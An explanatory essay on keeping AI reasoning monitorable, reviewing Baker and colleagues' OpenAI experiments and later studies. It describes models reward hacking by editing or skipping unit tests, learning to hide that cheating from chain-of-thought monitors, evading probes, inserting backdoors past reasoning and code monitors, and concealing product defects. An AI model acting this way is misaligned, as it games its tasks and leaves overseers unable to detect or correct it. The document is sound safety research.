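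Another threat is direct supervision of the reasoning, such as rewarding it for being shorter, more valid, in a certain style or free of offensive content. This includes the process supervision that Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues wanted for safety reasons. Korbak and colleagues say that process supervision could make a model reason more safely and help people supervise work that is hard to evaluate, but might also make the chain of thought a less faithful record of how the model decides. Rewards on outputs are a separate threat because they put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of either kind of pressure a chain of thought can withstand.

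The last of the four is a change of architecture, which Korbak called probably the most worrying. The table compares designs using the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the number of values in each layer's activations, *T* the number of tokens and *T*꜀ the number of steps in the chain of thought. The expressions leave out constant factors.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
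|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which carries its internal state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds activations back in instead of tokens | *L* × *T*꜀ × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Memory of unreadable activations that lasts between queries | No limit in these terms |

Doubling the length of a long text nearly doubles the opaque depth of a recurrent network but barely changes that of a Transformer. With latent reasoning, each extra step increases how much the model can compute out of sight, unless someone learns to read the activations. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, have less opaque depth than ordinary models.

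Rewarding the reasoning mainly risks making a model less likely to write out its thinking, whereas a new architecture could remove its need to do so. A developer could therefore follow every rule about rewards and still lose the chain of thought as a source of information.

### What Korbak and colleagues recommend

They ask frontier developers to develop good measures of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a model's testing), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. Developers should also publish their methods and the limitations, and could stop if the evaluations turned out to have no value for safety.

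The paper gives examples of how developers might use the scores. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought might decide against it, or explain the choice in the system card. And if process supervision dramatically improved a model's alignment but slightly reduced its monitorability, the developer might decide that the reduction was justified.

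Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some process supervision could substantially improve alignment. They warn that a firm commitment to keep the chain of thought as it is may block such work, so they do not propose a ban on training it.

Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 100 of every million tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the attempts, so 10 get through. If training on the reasoning cuts the attempts to 10 but lowers the monitor's recall to 80%, only 2 get through, which is a good trade. If recall falls to zero instead, all 10 get through, as many as before, and the developer no longer knows about any of them. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know the true number of attempts, but after training against a monitor, a fall from 90 reports to 8 might mean either that sabotage has become rarer or that the model has stopped mentioning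 it.

Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show the chain of thought to users. Users could report problems, but a company that publishes its models' reasoning has a reason to make it look safe. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend public disclosure. It also advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought until interpretability methods, which study a network's internals, offer similar insight.

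### The absolute rule and the cost of keeping it

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) proposes a much stricter rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, his March response to the paper by Baker and colleagues. He distinguishes a model's output X, the method M it uses to produce X, and a technique T for analyzing M. He argues that developers should train only on X, never on M or T, because they rely on T to find out that a model is misbehaving. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a post that defends some exceptions, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the idea: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

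If a developer uses a monitor's verdicts as a reward, a good verdict may show only that the model has learned to satisfy the monitor, much as an exam doesn't show what pupils know if they have already seen the questions.

Taken literally, the rule excludes all process supervision and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language. Mowshowitz adds that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model, including repairing faulty training tasks, puts some pressure on the reasoning, and he calls this pressure very hard to avoid. In practice, even someone who accepts the absolute rule has to judge how much pressure is too much, unless they are willing to do nothing about what the monitor finds.

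Baker and colleagues gave narrower advice. They recommended against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models, at least until researchers find a way to do it without teaching models to hide their intentions.

An absolute rule against training on the chain of thought seems too strong in principle. All training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, and nobody concludes that developers should stop training outputs because models may learn to fake good ones. So whether a reward on reasoning does more harm than good seems to depend on what it targets and on whether complying is easier for the model to learn than evading. But developers have reason to demand stronger evidence before training on reasoning, because they have few good ways to check it, whereas they can check an output against tests and, up to now, against the reasoning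 behind it.

Leaving the chain of thought unoptimized may also reduce training efficiency or model performance. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes this possible loss as the monitorability tax. Baker and colleagues suggested that developers may have to accept it, because a small gain in capability may not be worth losing an effective monitor.

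Mowshowitz argues that companies have selfish reasons to pay for the extra computing. He thinks customers would often gladly pay several times as much for computing if an important task became 10% more reliable. He would also prefer one employee he could count on to three he had to watch. But in early 2025 he did not think the dangers justified large extra computing costs yet. He also expects companies to spend too little on making models safe, because some of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

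Competition makes this worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects developers to find that less readable reasoning improves performance and then to abandon readable reasoning to keep up, unless companies and governments coordinate. Korbak and colleagues propose weighing each case on its merits. Companies may accept this more readily than a ban because it restricts them less, but it is also easier to erode, since each of many small losses could look justified at the time.

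### Would the chain of thought reveal what matters?

Developers who leave the chain of thought unoptimized don't reward it for looking good, but they don't reward it for accuracy either, so critics have asked why it would describe the model accurately. Defenders reply that outcome-based training doesn't reward good grammar either, yet many reasoning models write grammatical English because they learned to before that training began. Habits from pretraining can persist without a reward, but they can also fade, so Anwar and colleagues conclude that developers should train for monitorability explicitly.

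Korbak and colleagues also concede that some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning, and that there will be more of these as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. They call it an open question whether the most serious harms require a lot of reasoning, but they think many do, especially those in which a model has to plan ahead and avoid detection, such as sabotaging a project or copying its own weights to another computer.

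The set of tasks that need written reasoning may also shrink as models improve. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda report that recent frontier models can already do some consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in their tokens, without being trained to do so. They point out that developers have a commercial reason to encourage this, because a model that does more in each forward pass is cheaper to run. Korbak and colleagues expected this trend and list it among the limitations of their proposal.

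In some experiments, a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions the hint, which is a more direct challenge. Korbak thinks people have read too much into these results, because researchers often use questions the model can answer without reasoning. The text may then only justify an answer the model had already reached. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring worked almost perfectly on tasks that did require a chain of thought.

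*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that reply holds in general. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose among ten thyroid diagnoses for patients described by 22 attributes. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a chain of thought. They then sampled the model's reasoning many times, both with the full description and with one attribute, such as the patient's sex, removed.

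If a model is right in 50 of 100 attempts with the attribute and 40 without it, at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, must have depended on the attribute. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chain of thought almost never included either as a reason.

These attributes could still have affected the answer separately, after the necessary reasoning was over. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without the attribute, stopped it at the point where the answer had settled, and inserted the attribute there. Sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry had 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the written reasoning, probably by shifting many steps slightly.

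This is a serious problem for monitors that look for bias. In the earlier hiring example, Tim's sex could influence a long and necessary comparison of two careers without appearing in it. The problem matters less for monitors that look for plots. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a monitor will catch behavior that takes up enough consecutive steps of its own, as a plan to copy a model's weights presumably would. They haven't tested this, and their experiments covered only harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters. Necessity looks like a good reason to expect monitors to notice elaborate schemes, but not everything that sways a decision.

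Finally, a model may detect that someone is reading its chain of thought. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who later co-wrote the position paper, agreed in March 2025 that it was probably better not to optimize the chain of thought. But he worried that people saw this as a panacea, since a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of the text. Korbak and colleagues concede that more advanced models may suppress thinking aloud and, where they need to write out their reasoning, disguise it. Disguising reasoning should be harder than leaving it out, because the text has to mislead the reader while remaining useful to the model. The researchers want red teams, groups that try to defeat a safety measure, to find out whether models can do this before anyone relies on a monitor, and they recommend monitoring only as an addition to other safety work.

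## Does penalizing bad reasoning remove the behavior or hide it?

If a monitor can catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, a natural next step is to train the model with a penalty for reasoning the monitor flags. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of whether this stops a model from cheating or only from writing about it. They found both effects in the same experiment, and cheating fell most before the model began leaving it out of its reasoning.

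### What the monitor caught in a real training run

Baker and colleagues first used a monitor that did not affect the reward. OpenAI was training its most capable reasoning model at the time, partly on tasks that required changing a codebase so that all its unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works, passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a chain of thought, with a simple prompt to look for attempts by the model in training to get around the tests.

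During training, the reasoning model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognizable text in the code, so once the researchers knew about the shortcuts, they could count them with a simple text search. They used this count to compare a monitor given only the model's actions and outputs with one also given its reasoning.

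| What the monitor saw | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flags that caught one of these two shortcuts. It understates how good both monitors were, because a correct flag on any other kind of cheating counts as a mistake. Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed cases from 40% to 5% but slightly lowered precision. GPT-4o was much weaker at programming than the model it monitored. Supporters of checkability training want weak models to supervise strong ones, and GPT-4o did so here even though the stronger model had not been trained for legibility.

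The monitor also flagged rarer cheats that worked only on particular problems, such as placeholder functions that passed weak tests. The researchers rarely found a cheat that the monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically. The 95% figure therefore applies only to two crude shortcuts, and nobody knows how many other cheats both the monitor and the researchers missed.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

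For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model on the same kind of task. To tell when it was cheating, they left the tests and the testing software editable but told the model in the prompt not to change them. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the model had left them but failed at least one after they restored the originals.

Suppose a function should return 0 but returns 1. If the model changes the test to expect 1, the code passes the edited test but still fails the original, so the solution counts as cheating. This definition misses other cheats, such as hard-coding the expected answers, so it gives a lower bound on cheating. On inspection, though, editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily.

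The researchers first trained a baseline model with a reward only for passing the tests. The model soon learned to edit the tests instead of fixing the code, and it described this in its reasoning. A GPT-4o monitor that saw only the reasoning, not the actions, caught almost every case by halfway through training. The researchers had not retrained the monitor, and its recall rose because the model cheated more openly as training went on.

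The researchers then trained a second model with a reward that required it to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Early in training, this model solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated no more often. It kept its lead in honest solutions throughout training and cheated less over the whole run.

But the model still learned to cheat at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. The reasoning before these cheats read like ordinary debugging. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, meaning that the model keeps cheating but its chain of thought no longer reveals it.

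Penalizing bad reasoning removed some of the cheating and hid nearly all of the rest. The researchers could tell the two effects apart only because they themselves had set up the opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's announcement, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), emphasizes the cheating that remained. Its subtitle says that penalizing bad thoughts "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior", which is fair but easy to misremember as a claim that the penalty only hid the cheating.

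### Rejecting flagged answers instead

A developer can also leave the monitor out of training and use it to filter answers afterwards. Baker and colleagues simulated this by letting each model try a task up to 32 times, until the monitor accepted an attempt. This comparison is fairer to the baseline because both models benefit somewhat from the monitor, but the baseline needs more compute to run because of the repeated sampling.

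Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the filtered baseline and cheated at the same rate. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly for the penalized model but stayed low for the baseline. Filtering had almost no effect on the penalized model because it had already learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted.

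Penalizing a model can make it cheat less but still let more cheats past the monitor. Suppose, hypothetically, that the baseline model cheats in 80 of 100 attempts and the monitor catches 95% of those cheats. The monitor lets through 4 cheats and 20 honest attempts, so about 17% of accepted answers are cheats. If the penalized model cheats in 40 of 100 attempts but the monitor catches only 5% of those cheats, it lets through 38 cheats and 60 honest attempts, so about 39% of accepted answers are cheats.

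The baseline may produce nothing usable. By the middle of training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the baseline's attempts. This is bad for a customer who wants working code, but the developer can see from it that the model has learned to cheat and that something in the training needs fixing.

### Why honesty can rise before it falls

Both halves of the result can come from the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if the tests pass and the monitor flags nothing, and 0 otherwise. The model can do three things, with these illustrative average rewards:

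- If it announces a hack and carries it out, the tests pass but the monitor catches it 95% of the time, so it earns 0.05.
- If it tries honestly, it succeeds 30% of the time and the monitor leaves it alone, so it earns 0.30.
- If it hacks without saying so, the tests pass and the monitor flags it 5% of the time, so it earns 0.95.

The unstated hack gets by far the highest reward, but reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. Suppose 50% of attempts are initially stated hacks, 49% are honest and 1% are unstated hacks. A simple simulation of training multiplies each share by its average reward in every round, then rescales the shares to total 100%. In the first round, the honest share becomes 49 × 0.30 = 14.7 out of a total of 18.15, or 81%.

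| Round | Stated hacks | Honest attempts | Unstated hacks | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 49% | 1% | 93% |
| 1 | 14% | 81% | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 2% | 81% | 17% | 16% |
| 3 | under 1% | 61% | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | under 1% | 33% | 67% | 5% |
| 5 | under 1% | 13% | 87% | 5% |

At first the stated hacks drop sharply, and honest attempts take over most of their share because they are common and earn more reward than the stated hacks. Unstated hacks grow by a larger factor each round, but they start out so rare that they take several rounds to catch up. By round 2, hacking has fallen from 51% to 19% of attempts, and flags from 48% to 3%. A developer who looked only at the flags would probably continue training, and over the next three rounds unstated hacks would replace most of the honest attempts.

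Without the penalty, both kinds of hack earn 1.00. After five rounds nearly every attempt is a hack, which is worse than the 87% in the table. But stated hacks still outnumber unstated ones 50 to 1, and the monitor still catches 93% of hacks. This resembles the baseline that Baker and colleagues observed, in which the model openly stated its hacks. The imitation leaves out a lot, including any improvement in the model's honest work, and its speed and endpoint are not predictions.

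Attempts that happened not to mention the plan received more reward, so training made them more common. This would happen even if the model never decided to conceal anything, though it is natural to say, as Baker and colleagues do, that the model learned to hide its intent.

The outcome changes if the developer restores the original tests before grading, because both kinds of hack then earn 0 and only honest attempts earn any reward. A partial fix can also be enough. An unstated hack that works on a fraction *q* of tasks earns an average of 0.95 × *q*, which is less than the 0.30 for honest attempts once *q* falls below about 0.32. So in this example, honest attempts earn more reward if the developer blocks a little over two-thirds of the hacks.

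Catching the hack in the model's actions has the same effect. The action-only monitor in OpenAI's frontier run caught 80% of the skipped tests and 40% of the early exits. At those rates, an unstated hack would earn 0.20 on average for skipping tests and 0.60 for exiting early. Training would not favor honesty over exiting early. It would favor honesty over skipping tests, at least until the model found cheats that looked innocent in the code too.

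The developer also has to decide how to reward a model that writes no reasoning. In their experiments on basic Python problems, Anwar and colleagues gave a monitoring reward of +1 when the monitor detected no hacking, −1 when it detected some, and 0.5 when there was no reasoning. A model that wrote no reasoning therefore received less than one whose reasoning looked innocent, but much more than one whose reasoning revealed hacking.

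### Why prover–verifier training is different

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model would accept, and people found those solutions easier to check. The two OpenAI experiments used rewards that differed in important ways, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

In the prover–verifier game, a program had the right answer to every problem, so a prover in the helpful role lost reward for a wrong solution that the verifier accepted. In the coding experiment, a hack that the monitor did not flag got full reward, because the tests were the only check on the work and the model could edit them. The restored tests would have been the equivalent of Kirchner's labels, but the researchers used them only to measure cheating, not to set the reward.

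Another difference is that Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier each round on new wrong solutions from a prover trained to fool it, whereas the GPT-4o monitor stayed fixed. A fixed monitor is more like the verifier after round 1, which new sneaky provers learned to fool with relatively little training.

Retraining the monitor might therefore help, but the developer would need to know which attempts were cheats, and a developer who knows that could simply stop rewarding them. So the monitor would have to learn from tasks where cheating is easy to detect and then work on tasks where it isn't. Retraining also can't help a monitor find a plan that the model never wrote down.

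Baker and colleagues treat the two approaches as compatible. They list prover–verifier training among the methods that might one day make reasoning easier to monitor, and suggest that developers might supervise only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest alone. Anwar and colleagues aim to train for monitorability, but they keep monitors' verdicts out of the training signal so that training doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade.

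### Repeating the experiment on open models

At first, the evidence came from one company's private models and tasks. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports the same effect in open models. Training rewarded the models jointly for the task and for the monitor's approval. The two settings were basic Python problems, which the model could solve honestly, and a task called Largest Island, where only hacking earned any reward.

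The second setting corresponds to an honest reward of 0 in the example above, so the penalty had no honest alternative to push the model toward. In both settings, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating. The effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's training system or on the lack of an honest alternative.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' activations. The probes still detected the hacks with high recall after the text no longer revealed them, so information about the hack was present while the model was writing its innocent-looking reasoning. This makes it less likely that the model was sincerely trying to solve the task and turned to cheating only at the end. However, the probes show only that the activations predict the hack, not that the model planned it.

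Adding the probe to the reward has its own problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to evade highly accurate monitors in a coding task by exploiting systematic flaws in both probes and language-model judges. Monitors suppressed hacking better when the reward gave the model more information about them, but the model also evaded those monitors more often.

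The same work gives some of the best evidence in favor of penalties. The researchers used what they had learned to build better monitors for two other tasks: a medical chat in which the model could earn reward by flattering the user, and a biography task in which it could do so by making things up. Hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% across repeated runs. Including easier problems in the coding task could also reduce hacking, as we would expect from the reward example, because a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain by cheating.

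These monitors were meant to detect the hacking itself, so the result is weaker evidence about penalizing the content of a chain of thought. In a very similar coding setup, the same small model wrote no separate reasoning and cheated on about 79% of test problems without intervention. A penalty based on perfectly accurate verdicts reduced cheating to about zero without harming the model's honest performance. When the researchers made 10% of the verdicts wrong, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs. So penalties can remove a behavior if the verdicts identify it accurately enough.

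### The same score with very different behavior

A developer may learn little from a low monitor score about whether training removed the behavior or hid it. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Python problems with one visible test and a few hidden ones. The usual hack was to hard-code the answer to the visible test. Because a hard-coded answer needs no working out, they penalized the model for settling on its final program early in its reasoning, rather than for mentioning a hack.

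To measure this, they cut the reasoning off partway and had the model write the program four times from there. If three of the four programs matched its original program, the score at that point was 0.75. One penalty combined the scores from five points in the reasoning, and another used only the score from a quarter of the way through. They trained the model three times with each penalty, changing only the random starting conditions.

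| Penalty | Median score at the end | Attempts that hacked, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 98% |
| Five points | 0 in every run | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One point | 0 in every run | 9%, 13%, 93% |

The median score was zero in all six penalized runs, while hacking ranged from 9% to 94%. With the single-point penalty, the run that hacked most had the lowest average score. In the bad runs, the model began its reasoning with general remarks about planning and settled on the hack after the point that the penalty checked. Before training, both penalties had passed a test on fixed examples, separating hacks from honest solutions moderately well.

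Zhou and Tao also tried a probe, but their setup had a more obvious problem. They had checked the probe at the end of the program, but during training they read it at a later point in the text, where its score was practically zero from the first recorded step. All three runs ended with at least 95% hacking. This shouldn't be counted as evasion, since the probe applied hardly any pressure, but a developer who saw only the score could easily have mistaken the low score for success.

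Three runs for each penalty are too few to show which works better. The researchers also chose a setting that did little to keep the model close to its original behavior, and they cite earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which evasion was common under such settings. In that work, models behaved honestly when stronger penalties were combined with a stronger constraint to stay close to the original model. The researchers conclude that developers need a separate check on the model's behavior, such as hidden tests, before they trust a falling score.

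Reasoning can also fail to reveal bad behavior when it isn't penalized. When Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on rewards that conflicted with the instructions, without penalizing the reasoning, their monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In one task, the models learned to write far more than the word limit while reasoning about how to stay within it. If a penalty replaces that kind of reasoning with something equally uninformative, the developer loses little information.

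### When models fail to hide their reasoning

Other researchers tested whether a model could be trained to scheme without a monitor noticing. They gave programming contest problems to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic. The model had to write a correct solution and insert a backdoor, a flaw that someone could later exploit. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for getting the backdoor past a monitor that read its reasoning, a monitor that read its code, or both.

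The model learned to present a blatant backdoor as harmless when it faced only the reasoning monitor, and to design sophisticated backdoors when it faced only the code monitor. When it had to get past both, it could no longer use its reasoning to improve its backdoors without triggering the reasoning monitor. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave similar results in preliminary tests.

This can be reconciled with Baker and colleagues' findings. Their monitor read only the reasoning, which they say is why such simple hacks were possible. Editing a test takes no planning, so the model can easily do it without mentioning it in its reasoning. If a second monitor reads the code, simple hacks no longer work, and more complex ones may need reasoning that the first monitor can read. Bürger and colleagues point out that before their experiments, every demonstrated monitoring failure had come from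 a task the model could do without its chain of thought.

The backdoor result may not extend to other settings. The monitor's prompt included much of the instruction that had told the model to misbehave, so the monitor had a rough description of what to look for. A real monitor would have to watch for many kinds of misconduct. Backdoors are also easier to recognize than, say, deliberate underperformance, which has more possible innocent explanations. The code monitor saw the programs without their comments, so the model couldn't use comments to persuade it. And the researchers couldn't entirely rule out that reasoning which seemed only to persuade the monitor also served some hidden function.

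The researchers also don't present their result as a case for penalizing reasoning. Developers use far more computing power in production training than the researchers did, so a model that doesn't learn covert reasoning in an experiment might still learn it in production. The researchers therefore see no significant evidence against the usual practice of keeping reasoning monitors out of production training.

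The answer may depend on how much control models have over their reasoning. OpenAI uses a harmless proxy for this control, testing whether a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A model that can't do this would presumably struggle to keep a plan out of its reasoning. Korbak has cited failures of roughly this kind as a reason for optimism.

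The weakness may be easy to train away, however. The nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) fine-tuned open reasoning models on only 240 examples of reasoning that followed such instructions. The models became meaningfully better at following them, both on the set used in training and on a separate test. This suggests that some of the models' current lack of control comes from having had little practice. It doesn't show that they could evade a monitor, because disguising a long plan is much harder than avoiding a word.

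### How much pressure is too much?

Nobody knows how much a chain of thought can be penalized before the model starts hiding its misbehavior. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the hiding began about a quarter of the way through one training run, with one model, one monitor and one kind of task. There's no good way to convert this into a limit for another run, because the size of the penalty, the length of training, the difficulty of the tasks and how far the model is allowed to drift from its starting point can all differ. Zhou and Tao's results show that chance can affect the outcome even when all of these stay the same.

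Baker and colleagues note that if developers had a general measure of cheating, they could stop training before obfuscation appeared and keep the benefits. They had a measure for edited tests. They don't know whether obfuscation would appear in every kind of task at once or at different rates, so a trap in one task may miss obfuscation in others.

The experiments also mostly test hacks that a model can carry out with little thought. If complex hacks need a written plan, a penalty might do more to remove them than to hide them, though Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models improve. The experiments used only prompted monitors. A monitor trained for the job, or one that reasons before giving a verdict, might keep detecting hacks for longer.

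OpenAI advises against strong pressure on the chain of thought. It also urges "extreme caution" with light pressure, which can make a model more capable and better behaved, because it is hard to tell in practice when a model has begun to hide its intent. This advice seems right for coding tasks where the tests can be fooled and nothing else checks the work. The case for a penalty is stronger when a developer has an independent measure of the behavior, but the developer can often add that measure to the reward instead of grading the reasoning. Some developers have since accidentally graded reasoning in production, and those cases are closer to the scale at which the question matters.

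## Does training only the answer leave the reasoning alone?

An obvious compromise is for the developer to reward the final output for being correct, clear and safe, and to compute no reward from the chain of thought. Users then get solutions they can check, and a monitor gets reasoning that nobody has graded.

The best argument for training only the answer is that the answer and the reasoning can have different readers. Suppose a user asks for help making a dangerous chemical. Baker and colleagues point out that a reasoning model may write down some of the forbidden material before it decides to refuse. If users could see the reasoning, it would have to meet the same usage policies as the answer, and training it to comply might also teach the model to leave harmful intentions out of it. If only a monitor reads the reasoning, the forbidden material does no harm and the developer doesn't need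 to train the reasoning to exclude it.

Current models seem to reveal more in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models on questions with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would miss more than 90%, although cut-off outputs account for a little of Step-3.5-Flash's figure. The answer mentioned a hint that the reasoning left out in only 0.5% of cases.

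These figures come from finished models, so they can't show whether the reasoning would have disclosed more without output training. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint swayed the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. The study suggests that monitors should flag any divergence between the two. That would work only while the reasoning discloses more than the answer. If output training removed such disclosures from both, they would agree and the monitor would flag nothing.

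The compromise also needs a clear boundary between reasoning and output, but a model can reason in its output too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* raises this problem when discussing how to test what models can do without a chain of thought. Blocking the text between the reasoning markers is not enough, because a model can work through the problem in its reply to the user. An agent may do the same in code comments or in messages it writes between commands. Rewarding the output puts direct pressure on any reasoning it contains, even if the developer has committed to never training on the chain of thought.

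### Shared weights and shared credit

Even with a clean boundary, output training can reach the reasoning in two ways. Drori and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. They follow from the form of the training update, which for a single response is proportional to

*A* × [∇ log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*o* | *x*, *z*)]

Here π(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes the reasoning *z* after the prompt *x*, and π(*o* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that it then writes the output *o*. Each ∇ term is the change to the weights that would make the reasoning or output in that term more likely. *A* is again the response's reward relative to its group, and in this case it depends only on the output.

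Both terms change the same weights, so a habit trained into the output can spread to the reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues described. How far it spreads depends on how the model generalizes. The model might learn "don't admit shortcuts to the user" or simply "don't admit shortcuts", and both get the same reward on outputs.

The other route is shared credit. The first term in the brackets makes the reasoning more likely whenever the output that follows it does well. This would happen even if separate networks wrote the two texts, because the reasoning affects the output. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests." After that sentence, a hack is a more natural continuation than a genuine fix. Similarly, a frank admission in the reasoning makes one in the output more likely. If the developer penalizes admissions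 in the output, training also discourages them in the reasoning.

Suppose a model always hard-codes the answers to the visible tests. A grader sees only the model's note to the user and gives a reward of 0 if the note admits the shortcut and 1 if it doesn't. After candid reasoning, which states the plan, the note admits the shortcut 60% of the time, so the average reward is 0.40. After bland reasoning, which leaves the plan out, the note admits the shortcut 10% of the time, so the average reward is 0.90. These numbers are invented. The same simple simulation of training as in the earlier hacking example gives these shares.

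| Round | Candid reasoning | Bland reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 44% | 56% |
| 4 | 26% | 74% |
| 5 | 14% | 86% |

The program is the same fake in every round, and no grader has read a word of the reasoning.

The table holds the link between reasoning and output fixed, but training would change that too. The model might learn to leave the admission out of its note regardless of its reasoning. If, after round 2, candid and bland reasoning both led to an admission 10% of the time, both would earn 0.90 and the candid share would stay at 64%. So the result depends partly on whether the model sooner learns to write a different note after the same reasoning or to write different reasoning.

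Training only the answer preserves monitorability best when the model learns to be candid in its reasoning and guarded in its answer. Hardly anyone would call such a model honest, but it is still better for the developer than one that is guarded in both.

Shared credit is often harmless, and it is how outcome-based training improves reasoning. The danger comes from graders that score how an output looks but can't measure how good it is. Graders of tone, helpfulness or apparent safety often have no known answers to check against.

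### Evidence that the reasoning changes

Drori and colleagues found that training models against monitors that read only the output could still obfuscate the chain of thought. Their result contradicts the simplest version of the compromise, in which a developer protects the reasoning just by hiding it from the grader.

Hadida and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* that the damage can spread beyond the tasks that had such a grader. Anwar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that obfuscation can arise without any feedback from a monitor of the reasoning and then carry over to new tasks. If so, penalizing admissions in a coding assistant's notes could make a monitor worse at detecting fraud when the same model keeps accounts. Testing monitorability only on the tasks used in training, or only on tasks where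 someone expected trouble, might miss this.

The word "can" in both titles is accurate, because the experiments show that the effect exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary training or how large it becomes. The models in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* had presumably received plenty of training on their outputs, and their reasoning still disclosed much more than their answers did.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, discusses a small amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading at OpenAI, a mistake developers try hard to avoid. The reviewer thinks it very plausible that spillover from output training affected the models' monitorability more than the accident did. He therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on preventing training on the chain of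 thought, since avoiding such training may not be enough to keep the reasoning monitorable. Nobody has published a measurement comparing the two effects in a production model, so this is a judgment about plausibility.

Training may make a model's reasoning less revealing even without rewards. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) trained a customer-support model on synthetic documents that first taught it to conceal product defects and then described a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat of shutdown. Its reasoning became less revealing, although the documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-OSS-120B, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials.

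### Closing the two routes

A developer can keep output training from changing the reasoning through shared weights by using separate networks for the reasoning and the output. A change to the output network that makes admissions of shortcuts less likely in the output then leaves the reasoning network unchanged. This doesn't stop shared credit, because the reasoning network would still be rewarded more for text that leads to a highly rated output.

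To stop shared credit, the developer can split the reward. The reward for doing the task trains both the reasoning and the output, while the reward for how the output looks trains only the output. In the example above, the grader's verdict on the note would change how the model writes notes but give no credit to the reasoning before them. Candid and bland reasoning would then receive the same reward, since the fake program passes the visible tests either way. But if the developer does only this, the same weights still produce both texts, so a habit learned in the notes could still spread to the reasoning.

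Drori and colleagues tested a mitigation for each mechanism and report a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training. Splitting the reward requires selective updates, which are also practical in other methods. Anwar and colleagues, for example, use one training signal for only the reasoning tokens and another for only the output tokens.

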